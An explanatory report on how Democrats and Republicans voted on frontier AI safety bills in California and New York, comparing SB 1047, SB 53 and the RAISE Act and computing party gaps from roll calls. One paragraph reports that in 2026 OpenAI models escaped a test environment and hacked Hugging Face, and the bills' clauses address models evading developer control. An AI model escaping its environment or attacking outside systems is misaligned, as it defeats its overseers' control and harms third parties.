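# Party politics and frontier AI safety bills in US state legislatures

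## What do frontier safety bills require, and how is partisanship in voting measured?

Frontier safety bills would impose duties on developers of the most capable AI models, to prevent catastrophes that the models might cause or help someone cause. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, got the first well-known one, SB 1047, through the California Legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it. A year later Newsom signed Wiener's narrower SB 53. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York, another Democrat, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. Illinois also had a frontier law by October 2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

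Democrats hold trifectas in California and New York, meaning they control the governorship and both legislative chambers. These bills could therefore become law there without any Republican votes, so their passage doesn't show what Republicans thought of them. Judging that requires the voting records, which are hard to interpret because the bills differ considerably in what they require and their texts changed between votes.

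### Frontier models and catastrophic harm

Capability is hard to define in a statute, so the drafters used the amount of computation that goes into training a model as a stand-in. All three bills set the threshold at 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act also covered a model only if that computation was worth more than $100 million at market prices. SB 53 has no such minimum. It counts computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, and it reserves its heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

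The bills address rare but very large harms. Each covers models that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models that, with little or no human oversight, do something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The two California bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, list cyberattacks separately and exclude harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere. SB 53 also covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

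MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state lawmaking, counted 1,102 AI-related bills in the 2025 sessions. Of these, 320 dealt with deepfakes and only a dozen, in nine states, dealt with frontier AI safety. A Republican's vote to punish deepfakes is therefore not a position on catastrophic risk.

### Three bills, four texts

Any comparison of the bills needs two columns for the RAISE Act, because the legislature passed one version in June 2025 and replaced it with another in March 2026.

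| | SB 1047 (final text, 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act as passed (June 2025) | RAISE Act as amended (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Those whose models took over 10^26 operations and over $100m of computing; those who fine-tune such models at large scale; also operators of large computing clusters | Those whose models took over 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500m in yearly revenue | Those with a frontier model (over 10^26 operations and $100m, or a distilled model costing over $5m) and over $100m in total training compute | As in SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
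| Harm threshold | Mass casualties (no number given) or, for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, $500m in damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1bn in property damage, in one incident | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1bn in damage | As in SB 53 |
| Main duties | Safety protocol and shutdown capability before training; testing and safeguards before release | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model | Publish a safety protocol; put safeguards in place before release | As in SB 53, in more detail; file a disclosure statement and pay fees |
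| Ban on unreasonably risky release | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30% | $1m per violation | $10m, then $30m | $1m, then $3m |
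| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed in 2024 | Law since September 2025 | Signed in December 2025, since replaced | Law, effective January 1, 2027 |

SB 1047 was by far the strictest of these. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required a developer to secure the model against theft, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write a protocol for testing it for dangerous abilities, all before training began. Before release, the developer had to run the tests, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Cloud operators had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved later changes to the thresholds.

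The burden of these requirements was disputed. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued in June 2024 that they were "not onerous", since they applied only to models costing over $100 million and broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. The staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), also records opposition from the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations.

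The first RAISE Act kept the heart of SB 1047 and dropped much of the apparatus around it. In the June 2025 text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the ban on unreasonably risky releases survives. The shutdown requirement, the audits and the rules for cloud operators do not, and the duties begin at deployment instead of before training. The fines look lower than California's percentages but start at the same place. For a model with $100 million of training compute, 10 and 30 percent come to $10 million and $30 million, exactly New York's figures. For a model ten times as costly SB 1047's ceilings would have been $100 million and $300 million, while New York's would have stayed put. (SB 1047 reserved those percentages for violations that caused actual harm or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety.)

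SB 53 takes a different approach, based on disclosure. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must write, publish and follow its own framework for managing catastrophic risk. The state attorney general can seek a penalty if the company breaks its own rules, but the law sets no minimum standard for those rules. The Assembly committee, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and listed the concessions Wiener made late in the session to meet objections. He dropped an audit requirement that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

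The September amendments to SB 53 narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, so loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the episode, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Wiener called the omission a mistake. SB 1047 would have come much closer to covering it, because its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

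New York's final law is close to California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Hochul objected to the first RAISE Act because it placed sweeping duties on large models "without adequate specificity", and that the amendments she negotiated brought it into line with SB 53. The replacement text from the New York State Senate (2026) copies whole passages of the California law. New York's law is still somewhat stricter. In *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Gounardes and Bores pointed to its 72-hour reporting deadline, its higher fine for repeat violations and its dedicated office in the state's financial regulator, an office that developers pay for through fees and that can write further rules.

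The order from strictest to lightest is SB 1047, the RAISE Act as passed, the RAISE Act as amended, and SB 53. This order is rough because SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to manage these risks, while neither version of the RAISE Act has a whistleblower section. SB 53's casualty threshold is also lower than the one in the RAISE Act as passed. But SB 1047 is much stricter than SB 53 on the provisions that would affect companies most: the power to stop a release, audits and the size of the fines.

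A legislator could consistently oppose SB 1047's ban on risky releases and support SB 53's publishing requirement. A difference between the votes on the two bills therefore does not by itself show that legislators changed their minds.

The same caution applies to different versions of a single bill. The version of SB 1047 described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* defined a covered model by computing power, without the $100 million floor, and also covered a further class of models. In June 2024 the bill still required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk, but by August it required only "reasonable care". SB 53 also changed between votes. In July 2025, after the Senate had first voted, Wiener added the duty on large companies to publish their safety protocols and announced the change in *Senator Wiener Expands AI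 Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. After the September cuts, the bill in the Senate's second vote was more demanding than the one in the first vote but less demanding than the July version.

### Passage, sponsors and not voting

A state bill normally goes through committees and a floor vote in one chamber, then through the same steps in the other. If the second chamber changes the text, the first has to vote again to accept the changes, a step called concurrence in California. The bill then goes to the governor, who signs or vetoes it. A California bill can therefore have two recorded floor votes in the first chamber and one in the second, in addition to committee votes.

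New York's governor can agree to sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass a second bill, called a chapter amendment, to alter it. Governor Hochul did this with the RAISE Act. She signed the original on December 19, 2025, the second chamber passed the amendment on March 11, 2026, and she signed the amendment on March 27 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The bill that legislators voted on in June 2025 was stronger than the version that became the lasting law.

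The word "sponsor" means different things in California and New York. In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and its sponsors are usually outside groups that promote it. The sponsors of SB 53 were the advocacy organizations Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. In New York, sponsors are legislators, and a member who cosponsors a bill publicly endorses it. BillTrack50 (2025), a legislative database, lists a Republican, Tony Palumbo, among the RAISE Act's Senate sponsors.

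California's voting records are easiest to misread when members do not vote. An ordinary bill needs a majority of all members, 41 of 80 in the Assembly and 21 of 40 in the Senate, however many are present, so not voting hurts a bill as much as voting no. The official record does not show whether a member who did not vote was in the hospital or was present and chose not to vote. CalMatters (2024), a nonprofit news outlet, reviewed the 2023–24 session and found 45 bills that had died because missing votes counted against them.

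Legislators miss some votes because they are absent. Assemblymember Megan Dahle, a Republican, missed more than half of her votes in 2024 because she was recovering from a stroke. Legislators also withhold votes deliberately. Bill Essayli, another Republican in the Assembly, told CalMatters that he sometimes does this "as a form of social politeness", so as not to upset a bill's author. Democrats also withhold votes, and CalMatters (2024) reported earlier that year on several public safety bills that died because Democrats had not voted.

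A blank in a California roll call, the record of how each member voted, may mean that the member opposed the bill without voting no, or it may not indicate a position. Other states do this differently. Colorado, for example, records absences separately from abstentions, though both count against the bill.

### Partisan coding and the party gap

Partisan coding is the process by which a policy comes to be seen and treated as belonging to one party. Almost any voter knows that gun control and abortion rights are coded Democratic in American politics. A new and technical subject like frontier AI has no party label at first, but it may acquire one, and that process leaves evidence that researchers can check.

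Sponsorship is the earliest of these signs, because a bill has sponsors before anyone votes on it. If only Democrats sponsor a bill, or if Republicans who once did so stop, that is some evidence of partisan coding. It is weak evidence on its own, because in a state where Democrats control the agenda, a serious bill will usually have a Democratic author whatever its subject. The LegiScan database's *CA SB53* (2025) labels SB 53 a "Partisan Bill" because its two sponsors were Democrats, yet no senator voted against the bill when it first reached the floor.

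The next signs of partisanship are votes and the arguments legislators make for them. A Republican who objects that a reporting deadline is too short is disputing a detail that an amendment could fix. If the objection is that the bill is another case of Democratic overregulation, it is about party, and no amendment will help much. National leaders can encourage this kind of objection by telling their party what such laws stand for. The last sign is whether ordinary voters divide along the same lines. These signs may not match, because politicians can split over an issue on which their voters broadly agree, and a president can denounce a kind of law that members of the same party still support in the states.

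Votes are the easiest of these signs to quantify. The party gap is the share of Democrats voting yes minus the share of Republicans voting yes, in percentage points. If 90 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans vote for a bill, the gap is 60 points. A gap of 100 is a perfect party-line vote with Democrats in favor. A gap of zero means that both parties supported the bill at the same rate, and a negative gap means that Republicans supported it at a higher rate.

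There are two ways to work out the shares, and they can give very different answers:

- Among votes cast: Democratic yes ÷ (Democratic yes + no), minus Republican yes ÷ (Republican yes + no).
- Among all members: Democratic yes ÷ all Democratic members, minus Republican yes ÷ all Republican members.

Party support can be measured as a share of votes cast or of all members, and the two methods can give very different results. AB 1990, a 2024 California bill on shoplifting arrests, passed the Assembly 44 to 1, with 35 members not voting, including 32 of the 62 Democrats, KQED reported. The only no vote came from Ash Kalra, a Democrat, so 29 Democrats and 15 of the 18 Republicans voted yes. Among votes cast, 97 percent of Democrats and 100 percent of Republicans supported the bill, a 3-point gap that looks like consensus. Among all members, the figures are 47 and 83 percent, a gap of almost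 37 points. The results differ because the first method leaves out the members who did not vote, including more than half of the Democrats.

Support for a bill can be measured among votes cast or among all members, and neither method is correct in general. Counting only votes cast treats a blank as missing information, which is right for a member who was ill but wrong for one who was avoiding the vote. Counting all members treats every blank as a refusal to support the bill. This matches California's rule for passage, but it counts a member who missed the vote because of a stroke as an opponent. It is sensible to report both figures. If they agree, the missing votes hardly matter, but if they differ, someone has to find out who was missing and, if possible, why.

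The Assembly has only 18 Republicans, so each one accounts for about 5.6 percentage points of the party's share, compared with about 1.6 for each of the 62 Democrats. Two or three Republican absences can therefore shift the all-members gap by more than ten points.

A yes vote from the minority party is also hard to interpret, whichever formula is used to measure partisanship. Near the main deadlines California legislators may face more than 200 votes in a day, according to CalMatters, and most bills pass comfortably however Republicans vote. A Republican therefore has little reason to study a technical bill on AI models, and may vote yes because nobody has raised an alarm about it. Republicans may also want to stay on good terms with the majority. Sean McMorris of California Common Cause, a good-government group, said a member who dislikes a colleague's bill may decline to vote on it "because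 they're going to be voting on your bills, too". McMorris was talking about abstentions, but the same motive could produce a yes vote on a bill that does the member no political harm.

A unanimous early vote is poor evidence that legislators strongly support a bill, though it does show that the party had not yet decided to oppose it. Actions that take effort or carry risk are better evidence, such as cosponsoring the bill, speaking for it in debate, or voting yes after industry has mobilized and the member's own party leaders have come out against it.

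## How did the parties vote on California's SB 1047?

California legislators voted on SB 1047 nine times between April and August 2024, not counting one procedural vote. No one voted against it in its first three committees. In the last week of August, nine senators, nine Assembly Republicans and seven Assembly Democrats voted no, and a month later Governor Newsom vetoed it. The dates and counts below come from FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

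| Date (2024) | Body | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
| April 23 | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
| May 16 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
| May 21 | Senate floor | 32 | 1 |
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8 | 0 |
| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
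| August 28 | Assembly floor | 48 | 16 |
| August 29 | Senate floor (concurrence) | 30 | 9 |

### Unanimous committees with Republicans missing

The early committee votes were less bipartisan than they look. The Senate Governmental Organization Committee approved the bill 11 to 0, with nine Democrats and two Republicans voting yes, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024). Two Democrats and three Republicans did not vote. Counting all members, 82 percent of the committee's Democrats and 40 percent of its Republicans voted for the bill, a gap of 42 points.

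Still, two Republicans voted for the bill in April, when it was stricter than the version Newsom later vetoed. It was a fairly easy vote at that point. The committee analysis in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists nine opponents, all business associations. No AI developer had yet joined them.

LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024) for the Assembly privacy committee's June 18 hearing shows eight Democrats voting yes and none of the three Republicans, Diane Dixon, Josh Hoover and Joe Patterson, voting. The bill's history records the result as 8 to 0. The party gap among votes cast can't be calculated because no Republican voted, but the gap among all members is 100 points, the maximum.

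Dixon, Hoover and Patterson voted no on the Assembly floor ten weeks later. That doesn't prove they already opposed the bill in June, but it makes it more likely that their silence then reflected reluctance rather than scheduling conflicts. Of the eight Democrats, six voted yes again, Jacqui Irwin voted no, and Liz Ortega was ill on the day of the floor vote.

### The Senate's two floor votes

The Senate voted on the bill in both May and August, so its votes come closest to a before-and-after comparison. The May vote was 32 to 1, with seven senators not voting, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). The August vote was 30 to 9, with one of the 40 senators not voting.

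Democrats held 32 of the 40 seats in May and Republicans held eight. The 32 to 1 result therefore does not show whether any Republicans supported the bill. If all 32 Democrats voted yes, no Republican did; otherwise, there was one Republican yes vote for each Democrat who did not vote yes. There was only one no vote, so at most one Republican voted no, which rules out organized Republican opposition in the form of no votes.

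By the concurrence vote on August 29, the Senate had 31 Democrats and nine Republicans, because Senator Marie Alvarado-Gil had changed parties earlier that month. The nine no votes fit a party-line vote in which one Democrat did not take part. In that case, the party gap was 100 points among votes cast and 97 among all members. The count would also fit a vote in which a couple of Democrats voted no and as many Republicans voted yes, though a near party-line vote is the simpler reading.

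Between May and August, opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine while support fell by only two, so most of the new opponents probably had not voted in May. At least one senator switched from yes to no, because at most seven of the nine opponents in August had not voted in May and at most one had voted no.

More senators voted no the second time even though the bill had been weakened, so the changes to its text don't explain the added opposition. Wiener's August amendments removed the penalty of perjury for false statements, limited the attorney general's power to sue and reduced the role of a proposed regulatory agency, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*. The bill's prominence had changed far more than its burden on companies. Few people had heard of this technical measure in May, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and several venture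 capital firms came out against it between the two votes, and by late August it was national news.

### Counting the Assembly by party

The Assembly vote on August 28 can be worked out name by name. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), the official record of the day, lists everyone who voted yes or no but prints no party labels. A different bill on the same day gives a convenient check. SB 1337, on elections, passed 55 to 17, and the 17 members who voted no were the chamber's 17 Republicans, every one of them. (The party had won 18 seats, but one was vacant by then.) Sorting the names on SB 1047 by the same labels produces this split:

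| | Yes | No | Not voting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46 | 7 | 9 | 62 |
| Republicans | 2 | 9 | 6 | 17 |
| All members | 48 | 16 | 15 | 79 |

Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron were the two Republicans who voted yes, and Mathis also spoke for the bill on the floor. The bill would have passed without them, since 46 Democrats voted for it and it needed 41 votes.

The party gap follows from the table:

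- Among votes cast: 46 ÷ 53 = 86.8 percent of Democrats, and 2 ÷ 11 = 18.2 percent of Republicans. The gap is 68.6 points.
- Among all members: 46 ÷ 62 = 74.2 percent of Democrats, and 2 ÷ 17 = 11.8 percent of Republicans. The gap is 62.4 points.

The two figures are close, so the missing votes don't change the finding that the gap between the parties was wide but well short of a party-line vote. Still, there were 15 missing votes, nearly as many as the no votes, and the journal gives a good idea of the reasons for them.

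Two of the 15, the Democrats Sabrina Cervantes and Liz Ortega, were on leave for illness. The other 13 were at work, and all have recorded votes on both the bill immediately before SB 1047, a housing measure, and the one immediately after, about product safety. They include the Republicans Megan Dahle, who had returned to work after a stroke, and Bill Essayli. Stephanie Nguyen, a Democrat, was presiding at the time, but she voted on other bills from the chair that afternoon.

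It is therefore reasonable to treat these 13 blanks as decisions not to support the bill, and only the absences of Cervantes and Ortega, who were ill, as missing data. Leaving those two out raises Democratic support to 46 of 60, or 76.7 percent, and the gap between the parties to 65 points, which is probably the fairest single figure for the vote.

Early press reports gave an earlier count of the same vote. *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’* (Ghaffary, 2024), published at 5:19 p.m. Sacramento time on the day of the vote, reported that the bill had passed 41 to 9. The Assembly had voted on it between 3:33 and 3:48 p.m. and was still working through other bills at 4:56. Members can add their votes later in the day if the outcome stays the same, and the final record has seven more votes on each side. The journal lists no vote switches on SB 1047, although it lists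 them for several other bills.

The earlier count was 41, the minimum for passage, which is why the first reports described a narrow win. About 14 members added their votes once the result was safe, and these late votes divided evenly. Some of these members may have been away from their desks, and others may have preferred to wait until their vote could no longer affect the outcome.

### Other bills on the same day

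A party gap of 60 or 70 points is hard to interpret without comparing it to the gaps on other bills. The Assembly passed dozens of bills on August 28, including several about AI, and the same journal records those votes. The table lists each party's yes, no and missing votes, in that order.

| Bill | Subject | Democrats | Republicans | Gap, votes cast | Gap, all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
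| SB 942 | Disclosure of AI-generated content | 58–0–4 | 15–0–2 | 0 | 5 |
| SB 892 | Standards for AI services the state buys | 59–0–3 | 16–0–1 | 0 | 1 |
| SB 1047 | Frontier AI safety | 46–7–9 | 2–9–6 | 69 | 62 |
| SB 707 | Textile recycling paid for by producers | 60–0–2 | 1–11–5 | 92 | 91 |
| AB 2655 | Election deepfakes on large platforms | 59–0–3 | 0–8–9 | 100 | 95 |

Republicans in the Assembly had no general objection to regulating AI companies. About half an hour before SB 1047 came up, the Assembly voted 73 to 0 for SB 942, which requires makers of generative AI systems to offer a tool for detecting their output and to provide for labels on it. Eight of the nine Republicans who voted against SB 1047 voted for SB 942, and the ninth, Jim Patterson, did not vote on it.

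Republicans accepted SB 942's rules about labels and rejected SB 1047's rules about disasters, but the bills differ in too many other ways for this contrast to show how Republicans viewed catastrophic risk. SB 1047 could stop a company from releasing a product, carried much larger penalties, and had been the target of lobbying all summer. Any of these could have lost it Republican votes, whatever those members thought about rogue models or biological weapons.

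AB 2655, which dealt with deceptive election content on large online platforms, drew a more partisan vote than SB 1047. No Democrat opposed it and no Republican supported it. Mathis, the Republican who spoke in favor of SB 1047, voted against it. The most polarizing AI bill in Sacramento in late August was therefore about elections and speech, subjects on which the parties already had firm positions.

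SB 707 may be the most informative comparison, although it has nothing to do with AI. Like SB 1047, it puts duties on an industry. On each bill, one or two Republicans voted in favor, about ten voted against, and five or six had no recorded vote. Their votes on SB 1047 look like their ordinary response to a Democratic bill that regulates business, so no special Republican view of frontier AI is needed to explain them.

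The party gap was smaller on SB 1047 than on SB 707, the recycling bill, mainly because fewer Democrats voted for SB 1047. All 60 Democrats present voted for SB 707, but seven of them voted against SB 1047 and another seven did not vote on it. SB 1047 received only one more Republican vote than SB 707.

### Democrats against the bill

The seven Democrats who voted no were Jasmeet Bains, Irwin, Evan Low, Kevin McCarty, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Luz Rivas and Avelino Valencia. They voted against their own leadership, as Speaker Robert Rivas and privacy committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan both voted yes.

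All seven supported other AI regulation. They voted for AB 2655 the same afternoon, and six of them voted for SB 942. Irwin presented SB 892 to the chamber, and that year she was also carrying her own bill, AB 2013, to make AI developers publish information about their training data. The seven must have objected to something in SB 1047 itself, or to the political trouble it had caused.

Much of the bill's trouble came from Democrats in Washington. In mid-August eight of California's Democratic members of the US House, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom that they would support a veto if the Legislature passed the bill as it stood. They argued that the bill concentrated on extreme and hypothetical dangers while neglecting harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and deepfakes. They also thought that the science of testing models was too immature to write into law,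 and that the bill would discourage companies from releasing models openly. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco, also opposed it. Ghaffary notes that these politicians shared the technology industry's worry about California losing its lead in AI.

Wiener answered most of these objections. He said that he would welcome a federal law but that Congress had a long record of failing to regulate technology, so California had to act. He told those who considered the dangers imaginary that the bill should then cause them no problem. But someone who thought the risk was zero could still object to the cost, because a company would have had to write protocols, run tests and pay auditors whether or not its models were dangerous. His reply works better against the claim that the bill would expose developers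 of harmless models to ruinous penalties, because the heaviest penalties depended on actual harm or an imminent threat.

The argument that the bill focused on the wrong harms is harder to dismiss, but it isn't really an argument against the bill. The Legislature could pass separate laws on deepfakes and catastrophic risk, and it was doing so that week. The objection that testing methods were immature was more serious, since SB 1047 would have made a company's right to release a model depend on judgments that few people yet knew how to make well.

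The critics objected to the bill's timing, its targets and its effect on a local industry, not to big government or Democrats, so their objections weren't distinctively Republican. They belonged to the same party as the bill's author, and Pelosi and Breed were also from the same city.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He had warned earlier in the year against overregulating AI but had declined to take a position on SB 1047 while the Legislature was considering it.

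Newsom's veto message focused on how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models might give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how a system was used, applying strict standards to a large model doing something trivial but none to a smaller one making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. And he worried that it could hold back innovation in a state that is home to most of the leading AI companies.

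Governor Newsom vetoed the bill but wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he promised to work with the Legislature on another attempt. That same month he signed SB 942, which requires disclosures for AI-generated content, and AB 2655, which addresses election deepfakes on large online platforms.

There is a reasonable answer to Newsom's main objection. A threshold based on computing power is crude, but the bill was about models whose abilities nobody had yet seen, and in 2024 the most expensive models were the most likely to have dangerous new abilities. A law that covered small models based on their use would also have reached many more companies, which conflicts somewhat with his concern for innovation. Still, Newsom's argument was about how to design the regulation, and a Democrat who agreed with Wiener about the danger could accept it.

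The Legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had passed the Senate with 30 votes, enough for an override, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short. More than six Assembly Democrats had been present but not voted. The Legislature did not attempt an override, and it has not overridden a governor's veto in more than four decades.

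### Was it a Democratic bill?

All four legislators who put their names to SB 1047 were Democrats, as were 46 of the 48 Assembly members who voted for it. A Republican who looked only at those numbers would have had good reason to see it as a Democratic bill.

Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047, often the first objection to the view that frontier AI safety is a Democratic issue, is weaker evidence than it seems. Democrats write nearly all the bills that reach a California governor, so nearly every veto by a Democratic governor kills a Democrat's bill. Such a veto doesn't show that the bill's subject has no party label. Labor law, for example, would still be a Democratic issue if Newsom had vetoed a union bill because of its cost.

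The positions of national figures suggest that SB 1047 had no settled party label. Prominent politicians don't usually campaign publicly against a policy identified with their own party a few weeks before a national election and expect no political consequences, but Pelosi and eight other House Democrats, including Khanna, did so with this bill. Elon Musk, who had endorsed Donald Trump in July, supported it. A legislator of either party who looked to national figures for guidance in August 2024 would have found no clear party position.

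During the summer, Republicans moved from a mix of voting yes and not voting to mostly voting no. The recycling vote suggests that this was ordinary opposition to business regulation once the bill became famous, although the same shift would be expected if the issue were starting to become partisan. Democrats were more divided over SB 1047 than over any of the other four bills in the comparison. In 2024 the bill had a Democratic author and a Democratic majority behind it, but the party as a whole had not adopted it.

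## Why did Republican support for California's SB 53 fall during 2025?

All ten Republicans in the California Senate voted for SB 53 on May 28, 2025. When the bill came back from the Assembly in September, the Senate accepted the final version by 29 to 8. Republican support most likely fell because the bill had changed substantially. The May version protected whistleblowers at AI companies and started planning for a public computing cluster. The final version also required the companies to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents, and it let the state fine them.

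Republican support for SB 53 fell in the Senate. The Assembly never held a floor vote on the early text, and Republicans there supported SB 53 at a higher rate than they had supported SB 1047 a year earlier.

### How the text changed between votes

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. No Republican joined its two Democratic sponsors, even in the months when Republicans were voting for the bill.

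After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. In its final report in June 2025, the group recommended more disclosure by developers, a system for reporting incidents and stronger whistleblower protections. Wiener expanded SB 53 in July to follow the recommendations. The table shows LegiScan's vote totals beside the bill's text at each stage.

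| Date (2025) | Body | Yes | No | Not voting | What the bill contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 25 | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 13 | 0 | 2 | Whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster |
| April 8 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 13 | 0 | 0 | As in March |
| May 23 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 6 | 0 | 1 | As in March |
| May 28 | Senate floor | 37 | 0 | 3 | As in March |
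| July 1 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 12 | 0 | 0 | As in March |
| July 16 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 10 | 0 | 5 | New since July 8: published safety protocols, a report with each new model, incident reports, fines |
| August 29 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 1 | 3 | As in July, without the audits that Wiener had agreed to add |
| September 11 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 12 | 1 | 2 | Narrowed on September 5 |
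| September 12 | Assembly floor | 59 | 7 | 14 | As on September 5 |
| September 13 | Senate floor (concurrence) | 29 | 8 | 3 | As on September 5 |

Hardly anyone objected to SB 53 until July. The April committee analysis in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) lists the opposition as "None received". The Senate Judiciary Committee recommended the bill for the consent calendar, a group of bills that a chamber passes together because nobody expects debate.

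The July amendments added most of SB 53's frontier safety provisions. At the July 16 hearing, Wiener agreed to also add yearly independent audits and a requirement that companies disclose whether they could shut a model down completely.

He withdrew much of this within two months. Besides the cuts to audits, fines and coverage, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists several less prominent concessions. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection. Companies no longer had to publish their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, and could send the state confidential summaries instead. At least one change broadened the bill, by lowering the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk from 100 people to 50.

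### The Assembly vote

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 to 7 on the night of September 12. The California State Assembly's journal again prints names without parties, but a vote earlier that evening supplies the labels. SB 63, a transportation bill, passed 46 to 20, and the 20 members who voted no were the chamber's 20 Republicans. Sorting the names on SB 53 the same way gives this split:

| | Yes | No | Not voting | Total |
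|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 55 | 0 | 5 | 60 |
| Republicans | 4 | 7 | 9 | 20 |
| All members | 59 | 7 | 14 | 80 |

The four Republicans in favor were Diane Dixon, Jeff Gonzalez, Natasha Johnson and Kate Sanchez. Carl DeMaio, Stan Ellis, Heather Hadwick, Josh Hoover, Alexandra Macedo, David Tangipa and Greg Wallis voted no.

Whether SB 53 was more partisan than SB 1047 depends on how one counts the members who did not vote:

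| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic support, votes cast | 86.8% | 100% |
| Republican support, votes cast | 18.2% | 36.4% |
| **Party gap, votes cast** | **68.6 points** | **63.6 points** |
| Democratic support, all members | 74.2% | 91.7% |
| Republican support, all members | 11.8% | 20.0% |
| **Party gap, all members** | **62.4 points** | **71.7 points** |

Both parties supported SB 53 more than SB 1047, whether support is measured among votes cast or among all members. Among votes cast, Republican support rose more than Democratic support, so the gap between the parties shrank, but among all members Democratic support rose more and the gap grew.

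Most of the members who did not vote on SB 53 appear to have abstained deliberately. All nine Republicans and four of the five Democrats among them voted on the gambling bill just before it and on a vehicle bill minutes later. The fifth Democrat, Tina McKinnor, voted on the vehicle bill but not the gambling bill, so she may have been out of the room until SB 53 had passed. Excluding her, the gap between the parties was 73 points, compared with 65 for SB 1047 after a similar correction for members who were ill. The vote on SB 53 was therefore somewhat more partisan, but only because the Democrats who had split over SB 1047 united.

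The nine Republicans had time to vote yes or no. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), a summary staff prepared for senators at 10:23 that night, gives the Assembly result as 45 to 7. Fourteen more members then added their votes, all voting yes, whereas the late votes on SB 1047 had split evenly. A Republican who disliked SB 53 could have added a no vote at that point without changing the outcome, but none did.

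Other votes from the same session help to place the Republican response. Each party's yes, no and missing votes appear in that order.

| Bill | Subject | Democrats | Republicans | Gap, votes cast | Gap, all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 80 | Energy | 60–0–0 | 20–0–0 | 0 | 0 |
| SB 404 | Hazardous waste | 52–0–8 | 13–1–6 | 7 | 22 |
| SB 53 | Frontier AI safety | 55–0–5 | 4–7–9 | 64 | 72 |
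| SB 63 | Transportation | 46–0–14 | 0–20–0 | 100 | 77 |
| SB 42 | Campaign finance | 59–0–1 | 0–20–0 | 100 | 98 |

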